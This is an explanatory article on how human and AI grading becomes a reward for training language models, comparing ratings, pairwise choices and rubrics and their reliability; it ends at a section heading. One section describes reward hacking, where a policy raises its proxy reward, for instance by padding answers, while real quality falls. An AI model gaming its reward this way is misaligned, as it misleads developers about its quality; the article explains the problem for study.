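# How rating granularity and rubric specificity affect reward models and the gaming of rewards

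## What are graders asked, and how do their answers become a reward?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. This makes the model fluent, but not especially good at answering people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models continue the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had been trained only to predict text, named George W. Bush and then rambled on about the governor of Florida, an online-gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

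Much of that change comes from training on graded answers. People, or other models standing in for them, judge what the model writes, and a formula turns their judgements into a single number, the reward. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. When the judgements come from people, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and for any prompt it has some probability of producing each possible answer.

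Graders can be asked a broad question, such as "is this any good?", or a specific one, such as "does the answer state the dose limit?". They can reply with a tick, a choice between two answers, a number on a scale or a list of separate verdicts. Only the final reward reaches the policy, so anything the graders aren't asked to report is lost before training starts.

Judgements become a reward in two ways. In the older method, people grade a sample of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to imitate their grading. In the newer method, a language model acts as a *judge* and grades every answer during training, often using a written list of criteria.

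### A reward model fitted to human judgements

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for the older approach with InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method carried over to ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers for about 13,000 prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. For a second set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The team split each ranking into pairs (nine answers make 36 pairs) and used them to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer was replaced with one that outputs a single score for a prompt and an answer. Finally, the team trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, using the reward model to score answers that nobody had read.

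Besides rankings, Lambert describes thumbs-up buttons, 1-to-5 ratings of a single answer, and comparisons in which the grader marks which answer is better and by how much, on a five- or eight-point scale. In the early work with the eight-point scale, researchers reduced each reply to "A" or "B" before training, so the reward model received no information about how strongly the grader preferred the better answer.

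To turn choices into scores, most teams use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Give answer A a score $r_A$ and answer B a score $r_B$. Then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With equal scores, each answer wins half the time. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means making this loss small:

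$$\text{loss} = -\log \, \text{sigmoid}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the other answer, and 2.13 if the score is 2 points below. The higher loss leads to a larger correction.

A single choice doesn't show the size of a preference, but many choices together do. If 73 out of 100 graders pick A over B, the loss over all 100 choices is smallest when A scores about 1 point higher. When each pair is judged only once, the reward model has to infer the gap from choices on similar pairs. Some teams add the size of the preference to the loss by hand. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant, used by Meta for its Llama 2 chat models, that subtracts a margin inside the sigmoid, so that a rating of "much better" forces a wider gap in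 scores than "slightly better".

Adding 10 points to every score leaves every probability in the formula unchanged, so pairwise data can identify only differences in reward, not absolute levels, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Comparing two excellent answers can produce the same record as comparing two dreadful ones. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, and they shifted the scores so that their contractors' own answers averaged zero.

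Ratings do carry a level. If a grader gives an answer the score $s$, the simplest way to fit a reward model is regression, with the squared error as the loss:

$$\text{loss} = (r - s)^2$$

When several people rate the same answer, the prediction that minimizes this loss is their average rating. Ratings of 6, 6 and 3 pull the reward model towards 5, even though nobody gave that score. For thumbs-up data, teams usually train a classifier instead and use its estimated probability of a thumbs-up as the reward. Teams can also turn ratings into comparisons. Lambert gives the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings. Its users pair the top-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one, which again discards the size of the gap between them.

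### A judge with a rubric

In the newer approach, the judge grades the answer against a written standard. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a *rubric* as a structured set of explicit *criteria* for assessing what a model writes. The idea comes from educational measurement.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the data company Scale AI, show the whole loop. Before training, a strong language model reads each prompt together with a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, with a weight for each. One of their medical prompts concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A heavily weighted criterion requires a clear recommendation of about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, and a lightly weighted one covers what the patient's test result means. During training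 the policy writes 16 answers to the prompt, and a judge, GPT-4o-mini in this case, checks each answer against each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_k c_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight puts prompts with seven criteria and prompts with twenty on the same scale. With a single criterion, "the final answer matches the known correct one", the formula reduces to the pass-or-fail reward that developers already use for mathematics and code. As an alternative to this formula, Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the entire rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. In a baseline with no rubric, the judge rated "overall quality" from 1 to 10.

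A reward for one answer does not yet tell the training algorithm which way to push. Gunjal and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, writes out the quantity that GRPO computes, the *advantage*:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

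Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The arithmetic is the same whether the rewards come from a rubric or a reward model.

Because of this arithmetic, both coarse and fine grades can cause problems. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the policy gets no guidance from the prompt. (The denominator is zero too, and *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a rival training objective, describes the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.) Coarse grades often produce such ties. Fine grades have the opposite problem, because the division magnifies small differences. In a group of four answers with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the best answer has an advantage of 1.73, and it has the same advantage if the rewards are 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72. If that 0.02 difference was noise in the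 judge's grading, the policy is still trained on it as strongly as on the difference between 0 and 1.

### When the reward and the quality part ways

On either route, the policy trains on a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what people want. *Reward hacking*, or gaming, means raising the proxy reward while the intended quality stalls or falls. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the risk to behaviour that earns reward only because it usually goes along with success and has no value in itself. Length is a common example. Thorough answers tend to be long and graders tend to like them, so a reward model fitted to graders' choices can end up rewarding length. This requires no intent to cheat, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scored well, including padding.

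*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) used one pool of paid labelers both to train its models and to judge the results, and warned that this gives a model an incentive to exploit quirks of the labeling process. High scores from the same labelers would not reveal such exploitation, so careful studies check the proxy reward against a *reference judge*, a stronger judge or panel that plays no part in training.

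*Overoptimization* is the pattern that reward hacking typically leaves over the course of a run: true quality rises with the proxy reward at first, then levels off and falls as the proxy keeps climbing (researchers have measured such curves). The standard brake is a penalty for straying. Instead of the reward alone, the policy maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL}(\text{policy}, \text{starting model})$$

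where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token, expressly against overoptimization. It limits how far a policy can go in exploiting a flawed reward. The flaw itself stays where it was.

*OR Else* cites a finding that the standard GRPO update can itself favour longer answers, so a policy whose answers grow longer during training is not necessarily exploiting a flaw in its reward.

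### Granularity and specificity

*Rating granularity* is how many distinctions a grader can express when judging an answer. It increases when the scale has more levels, when more aspects are rated separately, and when each judgement covers a smaller part of the answer. Lambert describes models that score every step of a piece of reasoning as wrong, neutral or right. This scale is coarse, but the ratings as a whole are fine-grained because every step gets its own score. *Rubric specificity* is how precisely the criteria define what meets them. If two careful graders could read the same instruction and look for different things, its specificity is low, even if the scale has many levels.

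The two vary independently.

| | Vague wording | Specific wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Coarse reply** | Thumbs-up for a "good" answer | Yes or no: "names the maximum daily dose" |
| **Fine reply** | 1 to 100 for "quality" | 0 to 10 for accuracy on dosing, with a written description of every level |

Rating granularity and rubric specificity are easy to confuse because they often change together. Chen and colleagues arrange rubrics on a scale of granularity from *holistic* (one overall verdict) through *analytic* (a separate score for each dimension) to *atomic* (a yes-or-no judgment on each minimal criterion). Moving along that scale usually changes the rubric's wording as well as the number of verdicts, so an experiment that compares a 1-to-10 quality score with a list of atomic criteria changes both variables, and either could cause a difference in the results.

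Each verdict in an atomic rubric has only two levels, but seven verdicts have 128 possible patterns, more than the number of points on a 1-to-100 scale. Most of that detail is lost when the weighted sum reduces the pattern to one number.

The contractors for InstructGPT filled in a form that combined all of these on one page. They ranked the answers, and the reward model was trained on those rankings. They also scored each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality, which is fairly fine-grained but quite vague, and ticked eleven yes-or-no boxes on matters such as sexual content and harmful advice. The boxes are coarser than the score but mostly more specific.

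### One question, graded five ways

The following example illustrates the differences, using invented answers, grades and weights. A user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. The short answer opens by warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these tablets, and that with certain types it can harm the kidneys. It tells the user to check with a pharmacist first and names paracetamol as the usual alternative. The long answer contains all of that, but only in its second-to-last paragraph, after a friendly explanation of how painkillers work, how ibuprofen affects blood pressure and what the main families of tablets are, along with some advice on salt.

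The generic rubric has four equally weighted criteria, close to the fixed set that Gunjal and colleagues used for comparison: the answer is correct, complete, concise and practically useful. The prompt-specific rubric has six:

- warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure or weaken the tablets (weight 5)
- gives that warning in the first two sentences (4)
- mentions the risk to the kidneys (3)
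- advises checking with a pharmacist or doctor first (3)
- names an alternative (2)
- explains how ibuprofen affects blood pressure (1)

| Method | Short answer | Long answer | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Up | Up | Both are acceptable | Any difference between them |
| Score from 1 to 7 | 5 | 6 | Both are good, the long one slightly better | What the extra point was for |
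| Pairwise choice | 4 graders of 10 | 6 graders of 10 | A narrow preference for the long one | The reason, and whether either answer is safe |
| Generic rubric | 0.75 | 0.75 | One is thin on detail, the other is not concise | Where the warning stands |
| Prompt-specific rubric | 0.94 | 0.78 | Which facts each gives, and that one buries the warning | Anything not on the list |

Used as rewards, these grades would train a policy differently. The thumbs-up and the generic rubric both give a tie, although under the rubric the two answers each lost a quarter-point for opposite reasons, which the total doesn't show. The 1-to-7 score and the pairwise choice both favour the long answer, and the pairwise split of 6 to 4 corresponds to a Bradley-Terry lead of about 0.4 points. Only the prompt-specific rubric favours the answer that puts the warning where a hurried reader will see it.

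The short answer scores higher on the prompt-specific rubric only because of the criterion about the first two sentences. Without that criterion, the short answer would score 13 out of 14 and the long one 14 out of 14, and the preference would flip. Somebody had to foresee that the position of the warning would matter. If the long answer also misstated the maximum daily dose, a judge who noticed the error would fail it on the generic rubric's vague "correct" criterion, and its reward would drop from 0.75 to 0.50. On the prompt-specific rubric it would still score 0.78, because none of the six criteria mentions the dose.

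## Are people and AI judges more reliable when they rate or when they compare?

Unlike the fixed grades in the ibuprofen example, real grades vary with the grader and the day. A person who gives an answer 5 out of 7 today may give it 6 next week, and a colleague may give it 4. The *reliability* of a set of grades is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from noise, such as differences between graders or days. A reliability of 1 means the grades contain no noise. When reliability is lower, a reward model or policy trains on the noise as if it reflected quality.

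### What a grade contains besides quality

To measure reliability, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a standard model that splits the score from rater $j$ for answer $i$ into parts:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all scores, $\alpha_i$ is how far answer $i$ is above or below that average, $\beta_j$ is how generous rater $j$ is, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. Ideally, a reward would depend only on $\alpha_i$.

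Raters differ in how they use a scale. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7, and people gave many answers a 7. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, gave a 7 to fewer than 5% of the same answers and mostly chose 5 or 6. If a generous rater grades answer A and a harsh one grades answer B, A can score higher even if it is no better. A rater's generosity can also drift, for example by rising after a run of bad answers.

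A *halo effect* occurs when one obvious strength influences how a rater judges other qualities. For example, a confident tone may also raise the marks for accuracy and completeness, so that separate ratings for all three hold little more information than one. Averaging over more raters reduces random errors, but it can't remove a halo effect that all of them share.

Comparisons suffer from *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed. Their prompt didn't let GPT-3.5 declare a tie itself, so every tie came from a changed choice. Running both orders keeps the bias out of the data, but it left 47.1% of about 42,000 comparisons tied.

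### Thurstone's case for comparing

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the classic argument for comparisons in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, and that these impressions form a bell curve around a typical value. When people compare A with B, they choose whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the typical values are $m_A$ and $m_B$, and the spreads are $s_A$ and $s_B$, then

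$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, another S-shaped function, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two impressions. The Bradley-Terry model has the same form, with a sigmoid in place of $\Phi$.

If both spreads are 1, the impressions are independent, and A is better by 1, A wins 76% of the time. If A is better by only 0.2, it wins 56% of the time, which is hard to tell from a coin toss without hundreds of judgements. As with Bradley-Terry scores, the size of the gap is estimated from how often graders disagree, so graders never have to decide what a "5" means.

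Comparing can also cancel noise. A grader in a generous mood is generous to both answers, which makes $\rho$ positive and shrinks the denominator. With $\rho$ at 0.5, a gap of 1 gives A 84% of the wins instead of 76%. Ratings can provide much of this benefit too. If one person rates both answers in one sitting, subtracting the scores removes $\beta_j$ just as well. Comparisons have a clear advantage mainly when different people rate the two answers.

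Thurstone's model also puts all answers on a single line, from worse to better. If A is more accurate than B, B is clearer than C and C is shorter than A, a grader may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small Llama 3 judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C in 10.8% of samples, and a larger one did so in 7.6%. People do this as well. For *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), 20 graduate-level students compared answers to 50 questions, and their preferences were often inconsistent, especially on the harder questions. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so some of that inconsistency is disagreement between students.

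### How many points should a scale have?

Psychologists have argued about the length of rating scales since the 1920s. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 respondents, mostly students, to rate five aspects of a shop or restaurant they had visited, such as its cleanliness. Each respondent used eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 points and one from 0 to 100. Within three weeks, 129 respondents filled in the questionnaire again. The table gives the results for seven of the scales.

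| Points on the scale | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two sittings | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Agreement among the five questions | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| "Allowed you to express your feelings", out of 100 | 18 | 40 | 64 | 69 | 73 | 73 | 79 |

If we read the first row as a share of variation, noise falls from 12% on the two-point scale to 6% on the nine-point scale, then rises to 10% on the 101-point scale. The two-point scale was significantly less reliable than those with 6 to 10 points, and the 101-point scale significantly less reliable than those with 8 or 9. The differences in the second row were not statistically significant. Respondents felt that the 101-point scale let them express themselves best, although their repeated ratings on it were less consistent.

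Other research broadly supports a limit of about seven points. Preston and Colman cite a 1985 simulation in which reliability increased as scales grew to seven points, then hardly changed up to 100. They also cite a 1971 experiment in which two or three points did as well as many. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales*, recommend four to seven points. Most of this work concerns attitudes and experiences, which are easier to rate than a page of medical advice.

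Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six language models score 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the average human score and the average AI score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. This is weak evidence for preferring 0–5, because its lead over 0–100 is tiny and 0–10 had the highest agreement on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so the experiment varied the range of numbers but not how many distinctions a rater could make.

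Their figures say more about how far to trust a single grader. The twelve people together had a reliability of 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, and the six models together had 0.944. These are the reliabilities of averages, though, and a standard formula links the reliability of an average of $k$ raters to that of one rater:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

The panel figures imply a reliability of about 0.65 for one person and about 0.74 for one model. For ratings of summaries, where quality is more a matter of opinion, the estimates are about 0.53 for one person and only 0.18 for one model. A policy trained on one judge's single rating of each answer therefore learns from a much noisier signal than the panel figures suggest.

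An AI judge may leave many of the levels on a rating scale unused. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and it gave two similar answers to the same prompt identical scores 66.5% of the time.

### Do written criteria make markers agree?

A longer scale doesn't define what its numbers mean. Schools and universities have long tried to define them with marking rubrics, and Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (2007). They concluded that rubrics can make marking more reliable, especially if they score each aspect separately, are specific to the topic, and come with sample answers or training for the markers. They also concluded that a rubric does not make marking valid by itself.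 Two markers who score an essay by counting its references will agree almost perfectly, but the count doesn't measure whether the argument is sound.

AI judges can also show position bias when they rate with a rubric. A rubric that describes each possible score works like a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that some models favoured the first score on the list and others the last. For most models, randomly reordering the list a few times was enough to reduce the error. A later section covers whether more specific criteria also make an AI judge more accurate.

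### When the same answers are both rated and compared

If ratings and comparisons measure the same thing, someone who rates A above B should also choose A over B. Bansal and colleagues tested this with answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Thirteen workers rated answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. Four workers judged each item. GPT-3.5 did both tasks on a much larger set. The researchers then converted the ratings into preferences (a 5 beats a 4, and two 5s tie) and checked them against the comparisons.

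| Verdicts from ratings and comparisons | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, about 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats therefore gave different verdicts on about 60% of pairs. Most of these mismatches involved a tie, and outright reversals were fairly rare. Still, the 40.6% agreement is not much higher than the roughly 33% expected if the human ratings and comparisons had been unrelated, with the same proportions of ties and wins.

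Some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the combined verdict of three others on the same task, and found 62.7% agreement, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Applying the same rule to the human column above gives about 63%, so workers who compared answers disagreed with each other about as much as with those who rated. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the table pools three workers' judgements on both sides, which should produce higher agreement than matching one person against a group. The format probably adds some inconsistency, but much less than the 60% figure suggests. The GPT-3.5 column is cleaner evidence, since the same model did both the rating and the comparing. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons gave different verdicts on 50% of pairs.

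Bansal and colleagues also tried a hybrid, in which raters saw both answers side by side and scored each from 1 to 7. The verdicts differed from those based on the original, one-at-a-time ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. Since the scale was the same, seeing the other answer may have changed how raters judged, or the difference may be noise. Only repeating the one-at-a-time ratings could have separated these explanations.

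Bansal and colleagues favour the explanation that ratings and comparisons conflict because raters attend to different qualities in each format. The pairs with conflicting verdicts tended to be close in quality. They suggest that someone choosing between two nearly equal answers falls back on one quality, such as accuracy, while someone rating a single answer judges it as a whole. They asked some workers for their reasons. In one case, those comparing preferred a dense answer and found the other dull, while those rating marked the dense answer down for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with denser answers getting higher ratings and more accurate answers winning comparisons. A few written explanations can show that attention sometimes shifts between formats, but they don't establish a general direction. The difference matters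 for training because a reward model learns to score answers on the qualities its graders attended to.

### AI judges: the case for ratings

Tripathi and colleagues argue for ratings because comparisons make AI judges easier to distract. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, recorded which one a judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. Averaged over four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the preference flipped about 35% of the time when the judges compared the answers and 9% of the time when they rated each one separately.

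A second test used answers that followed three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The researchers could check these by computer, so they knew when two answers followed the instructions equally well. Judges that rated answers separately gave equal answers the same score 85% to 93% of the time. Judges that compared them called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, even though they had that option, and usually chose the answer with the added style.

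Tripathi and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers, one fully compliant and one that broke one or more instructions, and then made the worse answer more assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer had broken only one or two instructions, while ratings stayed about as accurate as before. This partly answers the objection that a judge who gives nearly everything a 6 is rarely distracted only because it rarely notices anything. The ratings registered real faults, at least when the judge had been told to look for the broken instruction. The experiment left out GPT models and judges that reason in writing before they decide, so the 35% figure may not hold for stronger judges.

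*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) makes a related argument with two small OpenAI models. Their ratings of the two answers in a pair differed by an average of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale, and neither difference was statistically significant. The models still picked winners when asked to compare the same answers, but on many questions where the ratings were nearly equal, the winner changed when the question was repeated. The paper suggests that a forced choice makes a weak or non-existent preference look like a firm verdict.

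### AI judges: the case for comparisons

But equal ratings don't prove that two answers are equally good. Landesberg gave GPT-5 7,000 pairs of answers and checked its verdicts against reference scores that came with the dataset. GPT-5 tied 59.8% of pairs when it rated the answers separately, and 3.9% when it compared them. In 3,662 pairs, the ratings tied although the reference scores favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared those same pairs, it almost always chose a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% for pairs with similar reference scores to 94.1% for pairs whose scores were far apart.

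Landesberg also measured how much each format helps in picking the better answer. He counted 0% as no better than a random choice and 100% as always picking the answer with the higher reference score. Ratings scored 21.1% and comparisons 61.2%. (The 7,000 pairs included 500 with one deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised both figures.)

These results are compatible with those of Tripathi and colleagues. AI judges that rate answers separately produce many ties, which are correct when the answers are equally good, as in the formatting test, but lose information when they aren't. Comparisons pick up smaller differences, including some in style that the judge should ignore. So ratings suit tasks where the important faults are explicit and easy to name, while comparisons are more useful for separating good answers from slightly better ones.

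Ratings are also less consistent than the low flip rate suggests. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), AI judges rated each answer ten times, and at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the judge's most common score for that answer. Two of the judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to answers that had lost in an earlier comparison, which left little room to score better answers higher. One remedy, used by Tripathi and colleagues, is to average all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. A judge that assigns equal probability to 6 and 7 then gives 6.5, and some ties disappear.

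*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) points out that the pairs on which judges contradict themselves are often the ones that matter least for ranking answers correctly, because it makes little difference which of two almost equally good answers comes out ahead. This is also a fair defense of comparisons against the charge of instability when the goal is to rank answers. It is weaker for training with GRPO, which can turn a trivial difference into a large update to the model.

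GRPO also makes Landesberg's findings on ratings more worrying. GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all prompts and answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because the ratings mostly reflected which prompts tended to get good answers. GRPO discards that information when it subtracts the group's average. Landesberg did not train any models, but he did test other judges, and their results differed greatly. With ratings alone and four answers to choose from, GPT-5.2 achieved 69.4% of the possible improvement over a random choice, and Llama 3.3 70B achieved 18.6%.

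The number of judgements also grows faster with comparisons than with ratings. Rating 16 answers takes 16 judgements, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. In Landesberg's strictest test, which compared every pair among four answers and counted the tokens used, comparisons did worse than ratings, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

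## Does a finer judgement train a better reward model?

A single choice between two answers doesn't show how strong the preference is. In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that leads by 0.1 reward points wins 52.5% of its comparisons, and an answer that leads by 2 points wins 88.1%. Most preference datasets have only one judgement per pair, so either lead can appear in the data as a single win for the better answer.

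Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" record roughly how much better a grader thinks one response is, which a simple choice between two responses does not. But graders can be inconsistent about the size of the difference as well as about which response is better, so a reward model trained on these labels may not be more accurate.

### Why graded labels can be less noisy

The main statistical argument for grading comes from Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They turn each verdict on a pair into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1. A clear win for answer A is 1, a clear win for answer B is 0, a tie is 0.5, and "A is slightly better" might be 0.75. The reward model then trains on this loss:

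$$\text{loss} = -Z \log \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) - (1 - Z) \log \text{sigmoid}(r_B - r_A)$$

When $Z$ is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When $Z$ is 0.75, the loss is smallest if the reward model gives A a 75% chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.1 points.

The argument rests on one assumption, *marginal unbiasedness*:

$$E[Z \mid \text{prompt}, A, B] = P(A \text{ beats } B)$$

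The average label that people would give a pair must equal the share of people who prefer answer A. To bring graders' labels closer to this, Liu and colleagues suggest telling graders that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer.

If the assumption holds and there is unlimited data, the choice of scale makes no difference, because the average loss depends only on the average label. With limited data, it matters how widely the individual labels scatter around that average. Take the pair in which A wins 88.1% of the time. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.881 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.881 × 0.119, or 0.105. Now suppose graders use only 0.75 and 1 for this pair. To keep the average at 0.881, they must choose 1 about 52% of the time, and the variance is

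$$(0.881 - 0.75) \times (1 - 0.881) = 0.016$$

One of these graded labels gives about as precise an estimate of the average as six or seven binary labels. The advantage is larger for the closer pair, which has a win rate of 52.5%. Labels of 0.5 and 0.75 would have a variance of 0.006 for that pair, compared with 0.249 for binary labels.

Both calculations assume that graders use the two levels nearest the true value. If they have five options but pick only the extremes, the variance is the same as with binary labels, which is the highest possible for labels between 0 and 1 with a given average.

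Liu and colleagues prove a related result about *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well a family of models can fit pure noise: it is never higher with unbiased graded labels than with unbiased binary ones. To calculate it, one multiplies the loss on each training example by +1 or −1 at random, then finds the model in the family that makes the average largest. A family that does well at this can also memorise accidents in its training data. The proof turns each graded label into a binary one by tossing a weighted coin, so that 0.75 becomes 1 three times out of four. This adds noise without changing the average label. Lower complexity tightens the upper limit on how much worse a reward model can do on new data than on its training data, but the theorem doesn't establish how much accuracy a finer scale will add.

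To measure that, the researchers trained two small reward models on pairs from Skywork, a public preference dataset. A larger reward model, with 27 billion parameters, supplied a win probability for every pair. They drew labels at random from scales with two, three and five levels, so that the average label matched this probability. They also trained on the probability itself. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse answer.

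| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie option raised accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models, and going from three levels to five added less than one point. On held-out pairs from Skywork, going from two levels to exact probabilities raised accuracy by about half a point at most, roughly the same as the variation between runs. The researchers generated unbiased labels instead of collecting human grades, so the results are closer to an upper limit on what grading can achieve than to an estimate of what human grades would do.

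### What happens when the grades are biased

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, but every grader marks A as "slightly better", which is recorded as 0.75 instead of 0.6. The reward model then learns to score A 1.1 points above B, when the correct gap is 0.4. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because they all have the same error.

Individual binary choices from the same people would be much noisier, but their average would approach 0.6. A single binary label has an average squared error of 0.24, while the biased grade has a squared error of 0.0225. Averaging reduces the error from noise but not the error from bias, so the average of eleven or more binary labels is more accurate than the grade. Most datasets don't have eleven labels for one pair, but a reward model pools information from similar pairs, which has much the same effect. Slightly biased grades can therefore be better than binary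 choices in a small dataset and worse in a large one.

### Grades that developers collect and then discard

Developers often collect fine-grained ratings but simplify them before training. As Liu and colleagues note, Meta asked graders for Llama 3 to choose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better". It then treated the top two levels as identical and discarded pairs with the other two ratings. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) describes the same practice in several well-known projects. Graders used scales of 3 to 19 points, and the developers reduced their ratings to two or three levels before training.

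Kagrecha and colleagues tested how much fine grades help a model that uses all the information in them. They had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then used some participants' answers to predict those of 19 others. One method averaged the answers and shifted the result towards a typical distribution. The other trained a small neural network to combine the answers.

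When the researchers collapsed the answers to two levels, the network needed about 17 people to match the accuracy of averaging over 18. It needed about 10 with five levels, and 54% fewer people than averaging with all 11 levels. Averaging predicts the share of people who will score a question at 3 or below using only whether each person's own score was 3 or below. The network can also use how far below it was, and can adjust for people who always score harshly.

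That advantage depends on the network having many answers from each person, as it did here because everyone answered every question. A labelling project with thousands of graders who each see a small fraction of the data would benefit less. The network also needs extra answers to train on first. Kagrecha and colleagues estimate that for 10,000 items with 20 ratings each on a five-point scale, their approach would need about 20% fewer ratings overall. They did not train a reward model, and they assume that more accurate combined labels would produce a better one.

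### Putting the strength of a preference into the loss

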